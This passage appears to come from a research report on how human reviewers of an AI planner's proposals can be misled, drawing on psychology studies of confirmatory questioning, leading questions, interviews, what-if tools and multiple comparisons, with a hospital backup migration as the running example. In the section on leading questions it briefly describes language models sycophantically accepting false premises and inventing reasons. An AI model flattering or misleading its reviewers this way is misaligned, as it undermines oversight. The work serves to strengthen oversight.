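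If this carries over to plans, the hospital could have a capable AI question the planner once and give every reviewer the transcript. But Khan's questions were about a story that none of the judges had read, so no judge knew anything that GPT-4-Turbo didn't. A technician who remembers the cancelled backup service could ask about it, and a transcript prepared without that knowledge would probably leave it out.

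## How reviewers choose questions that confirm what they already believe

Reviewers who choose their own questions can draw on what they know, but they may ask confirmatory questions, whose likely answers support what they already believe. For example, a reviewer who thinks the hospital's plan is safe might ask whether the copying software detects errors. The planner truthfully answers yes, and the reviewer becomes more confident in the plan. But the answer would also be yes if the plan deleted the backups too early.

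This is different from both positive testing and biased reading. Positive testing means asking about things that should be true if one's belief is right, and it is often sensible because some of those things would be false if the belief were wrong. In biased reading, people give more weight to the parts of an answer that suit them. Rusconi et al. (2012), in *Confirming expectations in asymmetric and symmetric social hypothesis testing*, note that the information people look for may bias their judgment even when they process it well.

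### Testing whether a stranger is an extravert

The best-known experiments on this are in Snyder and Swann (1978), *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*. One group of female students at the University of Minnesota had to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and another group had to find out whether a stranger was an introvert. Each student picked 12 interview questions from a list of 26. Most of the questions suited either extraverts (how to liven up a party) or introverts (what makes it hard to open up to people). Each group chose more of the questions that suited the type it was testing for.

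In a second experiment, participants also held the interviews. Twelve judges then listened to recordings of the answers without hearing the questions. They rated interviewees as more extraverted, confident and energetic when the interviewer had been testing for extraversion. Most people can think of times when they were outgoing and times when they were shy, so they can supply evidence for either trait.

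The participants mostly had no reason to believe the idea they were testing. Some learned that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, but they still chose mainly extravert questions. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions did not help either. Only two of 30 participants chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and one of them won the prize.

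If just being given an idea slants people's questions, the wording of a reviewer's task may matter. The same technician might ask different questions when told to "check that this plan is safe" than when told to "find out how this plan could lose records."

### When people choose better questions

Snyder and Swann's list offered few good choices, since 21 of its 26 questions leaned towards one type of person. The psychologists Trope and Bassok objected to the study's conclusion in 1982. In their experiment, participants who were shown how likely each answer was for both types of person chose questions that separated the two. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes this experiment and several later ones.

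In a similar experiment from 1986, people had to work out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo. They saw that 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos eat iron ore. They strongly preferred to ask about features like wearing hula hoops, where the two percentages were far apart.

People do much worse when they have to look for the second percentage themselves. In a 1982 experiment, 65 advanced medical students considered a patient with a rash and a fever who had one of two invented diseases. They learned that 84% of people with the first disease get a rash, and they could uncover one more number. The useful one was the percentage of people with the second disease who get a rash, because without it they couldn't tell which disease the rash made more likely. Only 11 students chose it on both problems they received.

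Plan reviewers are usually in the same position as the medical students. They may know that sound plans use error-detection software, but nobody shows them how many dangerous plans also use it.

### Two questions about the same plan

Suppose 80% of plans like the hospital's are sound and the other 20% delete the last good copy too early. The reviewer can ask one of two questions, which get "yes" answers at the following invented rates.

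| | Does the software detect copying errors? | Is there a copy we know is good at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the plan is sound | 95% | 95% |
| "Yes" when the plan deletes too early | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the plan is sound after "yes" | 81% | 97% |
| Chance that the plan is sound after "no" | 67% | 18% |

The likelihood ratio of an answer is its probability if the plan is sound, divided by its probability if the plan is dangerous. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of a sound plan. A "yes" to the first question has a ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds barely move. A "yes" to the second has a ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which raises the odds to 38 to 1.

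Doherty and colleagues compare whole questions by their expected likelihood ratio. After inverting any ratio below 1, they average the ratios for "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. A result of 1 means that the answer can't change anyone's mind. The expected ratio is about 1.1 for the first question, which makes it almost useless, and 11.4 for the second.

Such a question does harm when the reviewer overestimates how strong the answer is as evidence. Suppose the reviewer asks five questions as weak as the first, gets five independent "yes" answers, and treats each as doubling the odds that the plan is sound. The reviewer would be 99% sure of the plan, when the answers justify only 84%.

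Both questions in the table are positive tests, because a sound plan should produce a "yes" to either. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) makes the same point about the extravert interviews. Asking how someone would liven up a party is a poor test because introverts and extraverts give similar answers.

### When positive tests are efficient

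Positive tests can still fail to expose a wrong belief. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule and could ask about any other three numbers. Many guessed that the rule was "increasing by 2" and tried examples such as 6, 8, 10. Every example fitted, so they became confident, but the rule was "increasing numbers". They could have discovered their mistake only by trying numbers that broke their own rule, such as 2, 4, 7.

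Klayman and Ha point out that Wason designed the task to have this effect. Positive tests usually work better when what people are looking for is rare. Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 steps from old plans, 50 of which turned out to be dangerous. A reviewer's rule of thumb for recognising dangerous steps also picks out 50, of which 30 really were dangerous. The rule has therefore raised 20 false alarms and missed 20 dangerous steps among the other 950. Checking a step the rule picked out has a 40% chance of exposing an error in the rule, while checking one of the others has about a 2% chance.

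However, checking the steps that the rule picked out exposes only false alarms, and the hospital cares more about the dangers the rule missed. Klayman and Ha's analysis suggests starting from known dangerous steps instead. If the reviewer checks whether the rule would have picked out each of the 50 steps that proved dangerous, 40% of these checks will expose a miss. A hospital could test its standard review questions this way by trying them on old plans that went wrong.

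### How phrasing affects honesty

A reviewer who has found the right subject can still ask about it badly. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of asking people about something they would rather hide. In one experiment, 219 people tried to sell a used music player that had twice frozen and lost all its songs. They would receive 5% of the price. The buyer, in fact a computer script, asked what they could say about the player, whether it was free of problems, or what problems it had.

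In another experiment, 101 people played hiring managers and met a job candidate face to face. They earned a bonus if the candidate accepted the job, but they knew that employees were still complaining about the firm after a lawsuit. In a third experiment, 900 people imagined an interview for an internship and answered a question about their own habits at work, such as gossiping or taking sick days when they were well.

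| Type of question | Admitted the player's fault | Admitted the complaints | Admitted the work habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| Presumes no problem | 61% | 39% | 19% |
| Presumes a problem | 89% | 100% | 28% |

Sellers who got the general question talked about other things, and 93% of them mentioned an attractive feature, such as the protective case. Among sellers asked what problems the player had, 23% mentioned an attractive feature. Sellers also thought that buyers who asked about problems knew more and were more determined, which seems to explain part of why sellers answered those buyers more honestly.

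For the hospital, this suggests asking "At which step could we lose records for good?" instead of "Are the backups safe?" or "Tell me about the backups". But in the experiments, every seller had a faulty player and every manager knew of complaints, so the results don't show how often a question that presumes a problem produces a false alarm.

### Leading questions to a language model

False alarms may be more of a problem with a language model than with the sellers. The sellers were honest partly because they thought the buyer might detect dishonesty, but that risk may not affect a model's answers. The model may accept whatever the question presumes, as part of a tendency to agree with its user that researchers call sycophancy. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' course-planning experiment, the model that made up a reason had accepted a false premise in this way.

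The same tendency would make "The backups are safe, aren't they?" a very poor question, because the planner might agree even if they aren't. A question that presumes a danger could lead the planner to invent one, but the reviewer can check that danger against the plan.

A reviewer can also test directly whether the planner accepts whatever a question assumes. The reviewer asks in one conversation how the plan keeps the records safe throughout, and in a fresh one at which step the hospital could lose them. If the planner accepts both premises, its agreement is not evidence for either. If it names step 23 in both conversations, the reviewer has a specific step to check, although a planner with a consistent false belief would also name the same step both times.

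### Interviews with random answers

Sometimes a conversation makes judgment worse even when nobody lies. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask whatever they like. The interviewers also received the student's course list and earlier grade average, and they learned that earlier grades were the best single predictor. Most then predicted a second student's grade average from the course list and earlier grades alone.

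Predictions made without an interview correlated at 0.61 with the actual grades, and those made after an interview correlated at 0.31. Participants would have reached 0.65 by relying only on the earlier grades. Dana and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail from the interview diluted the useful information.

In one group, the interviewee secretly stopped telling the truth halfway through and instead answered yes or no based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. Interviewers in this group found the conversation as useful as the others did, and their predictions were no worse. Dana and colleagues argue that people can build a convincing story from almost any answers, especially if they can keep asking follow-ups until they hear something that fits.

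People who only watched an interview often failed to recognize random answers too. In a second experiment, 64 students each watched a recorded interview, and in half of the interviews the answers were entirely random. Even after the students learned that this was possible, they judged 19 of the 32 random interviews to be truthful. In a third experiment, people preferred a random interview to none.

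The size of the harm is uncertain. The first experiment used only five interviewees and seven semester averages. In the second, predictions were about equally good with and without an interview. A real case also suggests that interviews may add nothing. In 1979, a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. They did as well as the students the school had originally chosen, both during their training and in the year after it.

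Predicting grades from a file is also easier than predicting a plan's safety from a one-page summary. A reviewer who has only the summary needs more information, and questions may supply it. The experiment more closely matches the case of a reviewer who has already seen that step 23 comes before step 31, then worries less about that order after spending 20 minutes hearing about the supplier's good reputation.

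### Seeking useless information and then using it

Waiting for an answer can also give it more influence than it deserves. In Bastardi and Shafir (1998), *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, students played a loan officer considering a mortgage for a graduate with a good job. Some read that the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, and 71% of them rejected the application. Others read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could find out which the next day. Three quarters chose to wait and then learned that it was $5,000. They now had the same facts as the first group, but only 44% of the second group rejected the application in the end.

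Most people in the second group would presumably have rejected a debt of either size, so they didn't need to know the amount. After waiting to find out, they seem to have treated the smaller figure as good news. Shafir got a similar result, according to Princeton University, when he asked dialysis nurses about donating a kidney to a relative. Of those who first decided to get tested and then learned that they were compatible, 65% were willing to donate, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were compatible.

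These were imagined choices with no correct answer, so they show that people's decisions changed but not that the decisions got worse. Still, a reviewer could easily do the same. Suppose the order of the steps is reason enough to reject the hospital's plan, but the reviewer asks whether the move will take the system down for two hours or ten. The planner says two, and the plan now looks better to the reviewer than it did before the question came up.

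A question is useful only if some answer to it would change the decision. Before asking one, reviewers could write down what they would do after each possible answer. If they would reject the plan whatever the answer, they can reject it without asking.

### What helps

Writing the questions before reading the plan or talking to the planner, as is often proposed, isn't enough to prevent one-sided questioning. Snyder and Swann's participants chose all 12 questions before the interview and still made one-sided choices. Writing the questions first would at least stop reviewers from adding follow-ups until they hear what they expect.

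There is better evidence for naming a specific alternative. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which people wrote questions that could separate two possibilities when the experimenters had named both, but not when they had named only one. Klayman and Ha report that a small change to Wason's number task also greatly improved people's success. Instead of learning whether three numbers fitted the rule, people learned whether the numbers were "DAX" (inside the rule) or "MED" (outside it). They tested cases that broke their guess even less often, but they now had two ideas to test and looked for examples of both.

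Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) note that the advice to consider the opposite is old. Recchia and colleagues followed it by showing some participants the model's arguments for both answers, which seemed to help when the model was wrong. A reviewer could apply it by writing "this plan can lose records for good" at the top of a page and collecting evidence for that claim as well as for the claim that the plan is safe.

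There is less evidence for letting someone else set the questions. Recchia and colleagues found that a model's suggested questions didn't improve people's accuracy. Other people's questions can even mislead. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers treat a leading question as evidence because they assume the questioner had grounds for asking it. If the hospital circulates a transcript in which a colleague asks how the plan keeps the backups safe, readers may assume the colleague has already checked that it does.

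Structured interviews put the same questions to every candidate. Dana and colleagues cite several reviews that found them somewhat better than unstructured interviews at predicting job performance. If reviewers asked the same questions about every plan, the hospital could also record the answers and later compare those for sound plans with those for faulty ones. This would give it the percentages that the medical students failed to look for. Reviewers may also need to see their own mistakes. In a 1981 experiment that Doherty and colleagues describe, people learned to look for the second percentage only after they had drawn a wrong conclusion, been told it was wrong, and seen both percentages together.

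## What-if analysis and the illusion of control

What-if analysis lets a reviewer question a model of the plan instead of the planner. If somebody else built the model, the planner has no chance to persuade the reviewer during the questioning. Business researchers studied what-if analysis in the 1980s and 1990s using programs called decision support systems. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996) describes the user's inputs as including both decisions, such as how much to produce, and assumptions, such as what demand will be.

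Several of these experiments found that people believed what-if analysis was helping them when it wasn't. The researchers' main explanation was the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975. Under this illusion, people expect more success than the facts warrant because they are taking an active part. Zakaria, Al-Sagoff and Ali@Ibrahim, in *The reliability and factor analysis validity of a new instrument*, mention a 1967 study in which dice players threw softly when they needed a low number and hard for a high one.

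Overconfidence is broader than the illusion of control. A reviewer who reads a summary and feels too sure of the plan is overconfident but has no illusion of control, because they only read it. To demonstrate an illusion of control, an experimenter has to show that taking part raised people's expectations of success without raising their chances.

### Scheduling a factory

In the main experiments, participants ran an imaginary factory. For each period, they chose how many workers to employ and how much to produce before they knew what demand would be. Zakaria and colleagues give the details of a later version. Demand starts at 2,500 units and rises by 100 each period, plus or minus a random amount of up to 200. The cost of each period is

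60 × (change in workers)² + 0.5 × (5 × workers − production)² + 0.02 × (closing stock − 300)²

The first term is the cost of hiring or dismissing people. The second is the cost of overtime or idle time, since each worker makes five units per period. The third is the cost of holding too much or too little stock. Participants don't know the formula or how demand changes. Before committing to a decision, they can enter a number of workers, a production level and a guess at sales, see the predicted cost, and try again as often as they like.

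In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991) found that what-if analysis improved performance for about half the participants in a task of this kind and worsened it for the rest. All but one said it had helped them, and participants kept this belief even when feedback showed that they had done worse with the tool.

If what-if analysis made no difference and luck decided each person's results, about half of people would still do better with it. Finding that half did better therefore does not show that it suits half the population.

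Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann ran two more production-planning experiments in 1994. What-if analysis had no significant effect on the quality of decisions compared with unaided judgment, but nearly all users preferred it. In the second experiment, users could also follow a simple formula that would have produced much better decisions, but they rated it only about as effective as what-if analysis. According to the 1996 paper, people who overrate what-if analysis may use it instead of something better, so the tool can do harm even if it doesn't worsen any single decision.

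A third experiment from 1994, by Kottemann, Davis and William Remus, is the closest to Langer's idea. According to Zakaria and colleagues, people who used what-if analysis were more confident that they could control demand. Participants could type in any sales figure, but this did not affect how many units customers bought.

### How every trial can look like progress

The cost formula shows how a person could get this impression from a tool that makes no arithmetic errors. Suppose the factory has 500 workers and 300 units in stock, and the manager correctly expects sales of 2,600 in the next period. The manager tries four plans.

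| Trial | Workers | Production | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 2,600 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 510 | 2,600 | 7,250 |
| 3 | 505 | 2,550 | 1,863 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,500 | 200 |

Each trial produces a lower cost than the one before, and the last cost is 99% below the first. The manager has come very close to the lowest possible cost for this period, about 191, so anyone would feel that the tool was working.

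But the manager has compared each plan only with the other plans they tried. The screen doesn't show what the best plan over the whole game would cost, or what the manager would have done without the tool. Demand keeps rising, and a factory that avoids hiring falls further behind every period. The next table compares a manager who always finds the cheapest plan for the coming period with one who ignores the tool, hires 20 people every period and produces what customers will buy. In both cases, demand rises by exactly 100 each period.

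| Total cost after | Cheapest plan for each period | Hire 20 people every period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 8,000 | 72,000 |
| 6 periods | 130,000 | 144,000 |
| 7 periods | 246,000 | 168,000 |
| 10 periods | 1,081,000 | 240,000 |

The manager with the tool is ahead for six periods but far behind after ten. By then, the manager has had many sessions in which every trial seemed to bring an improvement.

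Kottemann and Remus (1992) found a similar reversal with real participants. One group had a what-if model that covered a single period, another had a model that covered several, and a control group had no model. Both what-if groups did better than the control group in the short run but worse in the long run. The multi-period group did significantly better in the long run than the single-period group. A short horizon therefore explains only part of the harm, since even the multi-period group did worse than the control group.

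The hospital's reviewer could be misled in the same way by a simulator that covers only the weekend of the move. Deleting the old backups at step 23 frees storage, so the later steps finish sooner. The reviewer might try several schedules, each faster than the last, and settle on one that deletes the backups even earlier. The hospital would discover that records were missing only weeks later, when a doctor tried to open them.

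Feedback might not correct the illusion of control. A factory manager who has a bad period can blame unexpected demand, and nobody can see what the same period would have cost with a different method. Someone who runs enough trials may also mistake a lucky result for a good plan.

### What raises confidence

Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, looked for the features of a decision support system that raise expectations of success. They identified three:

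- building the model and entering the data oneself
- being familiar with the decision and with how to run the model
- a description of the problem that steers people towards the option that is also the correct one in theory.

People with higher expectations were more satisfied, in a better mood, and less inclined to think further before deciding, but their decisions were no better. They were also less likely to want to build another model and more likely to want to refine the one they had. This preference may be the experiment's most troubling result for plan review, because a reviewer whose simulator leaves out file corruption needs a different simulator but might keep adjusting the network speed in the current one.

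What-if analysis could raise confidence both because the user puts in effort and because the user sees many possible outcomes, including some good ones. Psychologists have found that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily imagine it, so seeing a few successes on the screen might make success seem likely. Participants in the earlier experiments spent longer on their decisions when they used what-if analysis, but Davis and Kottemann couldn't tell whether typing in scenarios or looking at the results had made them more confident.

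In 1996, Davis and colleagues therefore proposed an experiment in which everyone would receive the same ten scenarios. Half the participants would type them into the model and half would only read them. Within each half, some people would see the predicted results and others wouldn't.

| | Doesn't see the results | Sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the scenarios | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Types in the scenarios | Group 3 | Group 4 |

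Groups 2 and 4 would see the same information, so a difference in their confidence would have to come from the typing. This matters for static summaries too, because a printed page of ten simulated results would inflate confidence just as much if confidence comes from seeing good outcomes, but would be safer if it comes from taking part. Kahai and colleagues' results suggest that taking part has some effect, but they don't rule out the other explanation.

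What-if analysis doesn't always make people more confident. In an experiment by Melone, McGuire and colleagues (*The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, 1993), participants managed a company's cash and other liquid assets for 24 periods. All of them could see graphs of the assets' past performance, and half could also use a what-if tool whenever they wanted. The experimenters measured confidence in four ways at eight points, and mostly found no significant difference between the two groups in performance or confidence.

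The exceptions were the best and worst quarters of the what-if group, who were each more confident than the corresponding quarter of the control group. The average therefore hid the people a hospital should worry about most, those who did badly with the tool but felt sure of themselves.

Melone and colleagues also found that confidence was more inflated in both groups when people used a rating scale than when they estimated frequencies. A hospital that wants a less inflated estimate might therefore ask "Out of 20 plans like this one, how many would lose records?" instead of "How confident are you, from 1 to 7?"

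The measures have another weakness. Zakaria and colleagues wrote a questionnaire on the illusion of control for users of what-if tools and tried it on 26 business students. Some statements were about feeling in control of predicting sales, and others were about confidence that the predictions were accurate. Answers to the two kinds of statement were so closely correlated that the final questionnaire combines them into a single measure, so a high score could come from ordinary overconfidence.

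### Experiments in which simulation helped

The overall record of decision support is mixed. Davis and colleagues' 1996 paper lists some studies that found gains, some that found losses and some that found no difference. One of the clearest gains is in *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, 1988). Students in two sections of a business strategy course played a management game in teams of three for eight weeks, and only one section had a decision support system. The teams with the system made significantly better decisions. They took longer at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week. They also reported looking at more alternatives and being more confident, though neither difference was statistically significant.

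Decisions improved more clearly than confidence did, which is close to the reverse of the factory experiments. The teams had eight weeks to learn what their system was good for, and three people may notice a mistake that one would miss. But the study compared two classes, so one class may have had better students or a better teacher.

Simulation has also helped people to understand probabilities. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011), participants with different amounts of statistical training worked on seven well-known problems in which intuition tends to fail. A problem of this type is to estimate the probability that at least two people in a group of 25 share a birthday. The answer is 57%, but most people guess far lower. Someone who watches a computer draw one random group after another can see, without using a formula, that more than half of the groups include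 a shared birthday.

Participants answered the problems with and without this kind of simulated experience. Even those who knew little about statistics answered accurately after watching the simulated outcomes, and many preferred them to a description. In a second experiment, simulation also helped people use the results of a statistical analysis in investment decisions. In *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study, Soyer explains that people are very good at registering how often things happen when they see them one at a time.

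Investors may respond similarly. In a 2013 experiment, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley found that people who sampled a fund's possible returns put more money into it than people who read a numerical description. They were also more confident in the fund and thought a loss less likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the simulated returns are realistic.

Hogarth and Soyer call experience "kind" when it represents the situation accurately and "wicked" when it misleads. A clear description is better than wicked experience, but kind experience can be better than a description that is hard to follow. A one-page summary of a 40-step plan may well be hard to follow, so a reviewer could gain a lot from a simulator that provides kind experience.

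Users of the factory tool chose which cases to test, whereas the computer in Hogarth and Soyer's simulations drew outcomes at random. The share of outcomes on the screen in those simulations therefore matched the true probability. In what-if analysis, the user picks the inputs, usually while looking for a good result. If a reviewer tries ten settings and eight turn out well, that doesn't mean the plan has an 80% chance of success, because the ten settings aren't a random sample of weekends. A reviewer who varies only the number of files and the network speed will also never see file corruption, which a simulator would show if it drew enough weekends at random, even if the reviewer hadn't thought of it.

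The tasks also differed. Hogarth and Soyer's participants had to estimate one fixed probability, which people can do more accurately as they see more random outcomes. The factory managers had to find a good plan among thousands while demand changed, and a low predicted cost for the next period could lead them away from a good plan. Approving a plan involves both tasks. Random simulation helps estimate how often the plan fails, and what-if analysis is more useful for finding changes that would make it fail less often.

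### Whether the belief is unreasonable

Some researchers doubt that people have a special tendency to overestimate their control. In many experiments, participants have no control at all, so their estimates can only be correct or too high. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a study by Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, but underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time.

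A sensible person with limited evidence could show this pattern. If people start by assuming they have 50% control and give that assumption the same weight as what they observe, they will estimate 25% when the truth is 0% and about 68% when the truth is 85%. *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?* (2018) tested an emotional and a rational explanation for such errors and found partial support only for the rational one. Gossner and Steiner (2018) show mathematically that when people can't avoid misperceiving a situation, the least harmful misperception can include overestimating their control.

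There is some reason for caution about the mouse study. Gino, who co-wrote it, has been accused of data fraud in some of her other papers. She denies the allegations. Many Co-Authors, a website set up after they were made, includes the mouse study in its record of who collected the data for her joint work. But the statistical argument doesn't depend on the mouse data.

Later studies have also challenged Langer's own findings. Collins mentions a failed replication of one of her 1975 experiments. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to win. When it did, it was because some of them already believed the options weren't equivalent. Choosing a ticket takes much less effort than building a model,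 so these results don't contradict Kahai and colleagues, but they make "taking part" a less certain explanation for the factory results.

Perhaps the factory managers assumed that a tool made for planning would help them plan. That assumption is reasonable, and a few periods of feedback should hardly change it. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that the tool helps, meaning that it beats unaided judgment in 60% of periods, and 10% sure that it makes no difference. If the tool then does worse in six periods out of ten, the manager should still be 83% sure that it helps.

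On this account, the managers weren't foolish. Whether or not it is right, a hospital's reviewers would also trust their simulator too much, and none would see enough plans to find out. The hospital could learn more by pooling its reviewers' results. They could judge old plans, some with the simulator and some without, and the hospital could count how often each method caught the known faults. It would take about 200 comparisons to distinguish a tool that does better in 60% of them from one that does better in half.

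## False findings from free exploration of data

Trying many settings in a simulator or slicing a data set in many ways can mislead even a reviewer who has no illusion of control and no wish to confirm a belief. If the evidence contains random variation, some of its patterns will be due to chance, and a reviewer who looks more often will find more of them. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

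Suppose each look has a probability α of showing a striking pattern where none exists. The probability of at least one false finding in m independent looks is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If α is 5%, this is 40% after 10 looks and 64% after 20.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, illustrate this with a charity that sends its donors a different gift each year. An employee looks through the records and finds that unusually many new donors gave again in the year the gift was a USB drive. A statistical test of that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028, meaning chance would produce a difference at least this large only 2.8% of the time. But the employee had looked at ten years, and the data were random numbers. Correcting for ten comparisons raises the p-value to 0.306, which is not evidence of a real difference.

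### Forking paths

The number of looks at the data can be hard to count, because an analyst who runs only one test may have chosen it after seeing the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken compare this to walking through a garden of forking paths. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, define the problem as unaccounted-for flexibility in an analysis, which makes the conclusions unreliable.

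For example, a reviewer might look through the logs of a hospital's past data moves, notice that failures cluster on Sundays, and test for a Sunday effect. The result looks significant. If the failures had clustered among large files, the reviewer would have tested file size instead. Almost any chance pattern in the logs would have led to a test that seemed to confirm it, so the risk of a false finding is well above 5%, even though the reviewer ran only one test.

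### Scoring what people find

Researchers usually can't tell how many findings from real data are false, so Zgraggen and colleagues used invented data. Each dataset had 300 or 1,000 records describing either the customers of a shopping site or the subjects of a sleep study. The team paired the attributes at random, so that each was related to its partner and independent of all the others.

The 28 participants were students who had taken at least introductory statistics. They had up to 15 minutes to explore a data set with software for making and filtering charts, and they wrote down any observations about the wider population that they thought were reliable. The researchers scored 155 of these findings against the model that had generated the data. To score claims they couldn't check directly, such as a group's average age, they generated 100 million more records from the model.

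On average, 38% of a participant's findings were correct. The false discovery rate, the share of claimed patterns that aren't real, was 74%. Participants were nearly always right when they reported that two things were unrelated, but they rarely reported this.

The researchers then checked the same findings in three ways.

| Check | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Statistical tests on the same data, corrected for the number of reported findings | 11% |
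| Statistical tests on the same data, corrected for every comparison | 5–6% |
| Statistical tests on new data | 5–6% |

To count every comparison, the researchers joined each participant in watching a recording of the session and used eye-tracking data to see what the participant had looked at. They found 620 comparisons that participants had made but not reported, about four for each reported finding.

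Most of the improvement came from using statistical tests at all, so many of the false findings must have been patterns too weak to pass an ordinary test. Counting the unreported comparisons removed about half of the false findings that remained.

The 74% depends heavily on the set-up. In the shopping data, only 6 of the 66 possible pairs of attributes were related, so any relationship participants reported in the other 60 was false. Participants also had no reason to be cautious. Leilani Battle and Jeffrey Heer found in 2019 that people who explored data to answer specific questions were wrong at most 25% of the time. Their measure was different, but the result suggests that a reviewer with a specific question is less likely to reach a false conclusion than one looking for anything interesting.

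### Paying people to be careful

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, tested whether people correct for multiple comparisons when mistakes lose them money. Their 180 participants played a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable on average. The manager saw profits for only 20 of the 200 stores in each region. Participants judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time, in 30 rounds.

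Participants gained 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 if they were wrong. They gained 10 points for correctly calling a region unprofitable and lost 40 if they were wrong. The researchers set these values to encourage a false discovery rate of at most 25%, and paid larger bonuses to people with higher scores.

One group saw only a dot for each store. Another saw the average with a bar showing its uncertainty, and a third saw a curve showing how likely different averages were. The false discovery rate was 39% with bars and 34% with curves. People who saw only dots had a higher rate than a simple statistical rule that tests each region separately, which had a rate of 43–46%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses a stricter standard to limit the expected share of false discoveries, had a rate of 5–17%.

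People with a good display were more careful than the simple rule, but not careful enough, and they didn't become stricter when there were more regions. Only two of the 180 described adjusting for the number of graphs. Others became more cautious after losing points, and nine guessed at random some of the time.

Ignoring the number of regions may have been reasonable, though. Under the points system, calling a region profitable is worthwhile if the chance that it is profitable exceeds 64%, however many other regions are on the screen. The number of judgments matters more when one mistake can ruin the whole result, as it can when a reviewer approves a plan after checking 20 possible dangers.

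Participants in this experiment couldn't choose what to look at, and the gain came from showing the uncertainty. A fixed summary could also show uncertainty by giving a range for the number of records at risk instead of a single estimate.

### When each question depends on the last answer

A reviewer who bases each follow-up question on earlier answers can be misled much more than one who asks a long list of fixed questions. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 old plans and a list of 100 proposed warning signs of failure. The signs are all useless, and each has a 50% chance of being right about any plan.

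An analyst asks how many of the 100 plans each sign was right about. The counts are typically about four above or below 50. The analyst keeps the signs that scored above 50, reverses those that scored below, and lets all 100 signs vote. The analyst then asks how often the vote is right about the same 100 plans, and the answer will be about 79%. On new plans, the vote would be right half the time.

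If the analyst had chosen the combination in advance, a useless vote would have had less than one chance in a million of scoring 79%. But the analyst learned a little about the chance patterns in these particular records from each of the first 100 answers, then combined those patterns in the 101st and last question.

The example is adapted from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which asks how many questions about averages a random sample of n records can answer accurately.

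| Choice of questions | Answers given | Number of questions the sample supports |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Exact averages of the sample | Exponential in n |
| Each may depend on earlier answers | Exact averages of the sample | About n |
| Each may depend on earlier answers | Averages with a little random noise added | About n² |

These are growth rates for the worst case, so they don't imply that a hospital with 100 records can safely ask 10,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues also found a method that supports nearly exponentially many dependent questions, but it requires an impractical amount of computing. Other researchers have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can support many more than n² such questions. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the estimates of how much data is needed.

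Less accurate answers give more reliable conclusions because the noise hides whether a useless sign was right about 54 plans or 46, so the final vote can't exploit the difference. The proof uses differential privacy, a standard developed to protect people whose details are in a database. It requires that changing any one record should barely affect the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual records and can't fit a conclusion to chance patterns in them.

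The same team developed the reusable holdout, a set of records that can check many findings without wearing out. An algorithm in the 2014 paper shows the idea:

1. The system divides the records into several working sets and a holdout that the analyst never sees.
2. It answers each question from a working set and compares the answer with the holdout, adding noise to the comparison.
3. If the two roughly agree, the analyst gets the working answer and learns almost nothing about the holdout.
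4. If they disagree, the analyst gets a noisy answer from the holdout, and the system switches to a fresh working set.
5. After a fixed number of disagreements, the system stops.

With enough records, the system would detect that the vote scored 79% on the working set and about 50% on the holdout, and would report a figure near 50%. But few hospitals have moved their records often enough to fill several working sets. A company that sells planners to many hospitals might have enough data.

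### False alarms and false reassurance

In data analysis, a false finding is usually a pattern that isn't there. A reviewer can make this mistake by finding a danger in a sound plan or evidence of safety in a dangerous one. How the reviewer combines the results determines which mistake becomes more likely with more tests.

Suppose a sound plan fails a certain kind of test 5% of the time, a dangerous plan passes it 20% of the time, and the reviewer runs five independent tests.

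| Reviewer's rule | Sound plans rejected | Dangerous plans approved |
|---|---|---|
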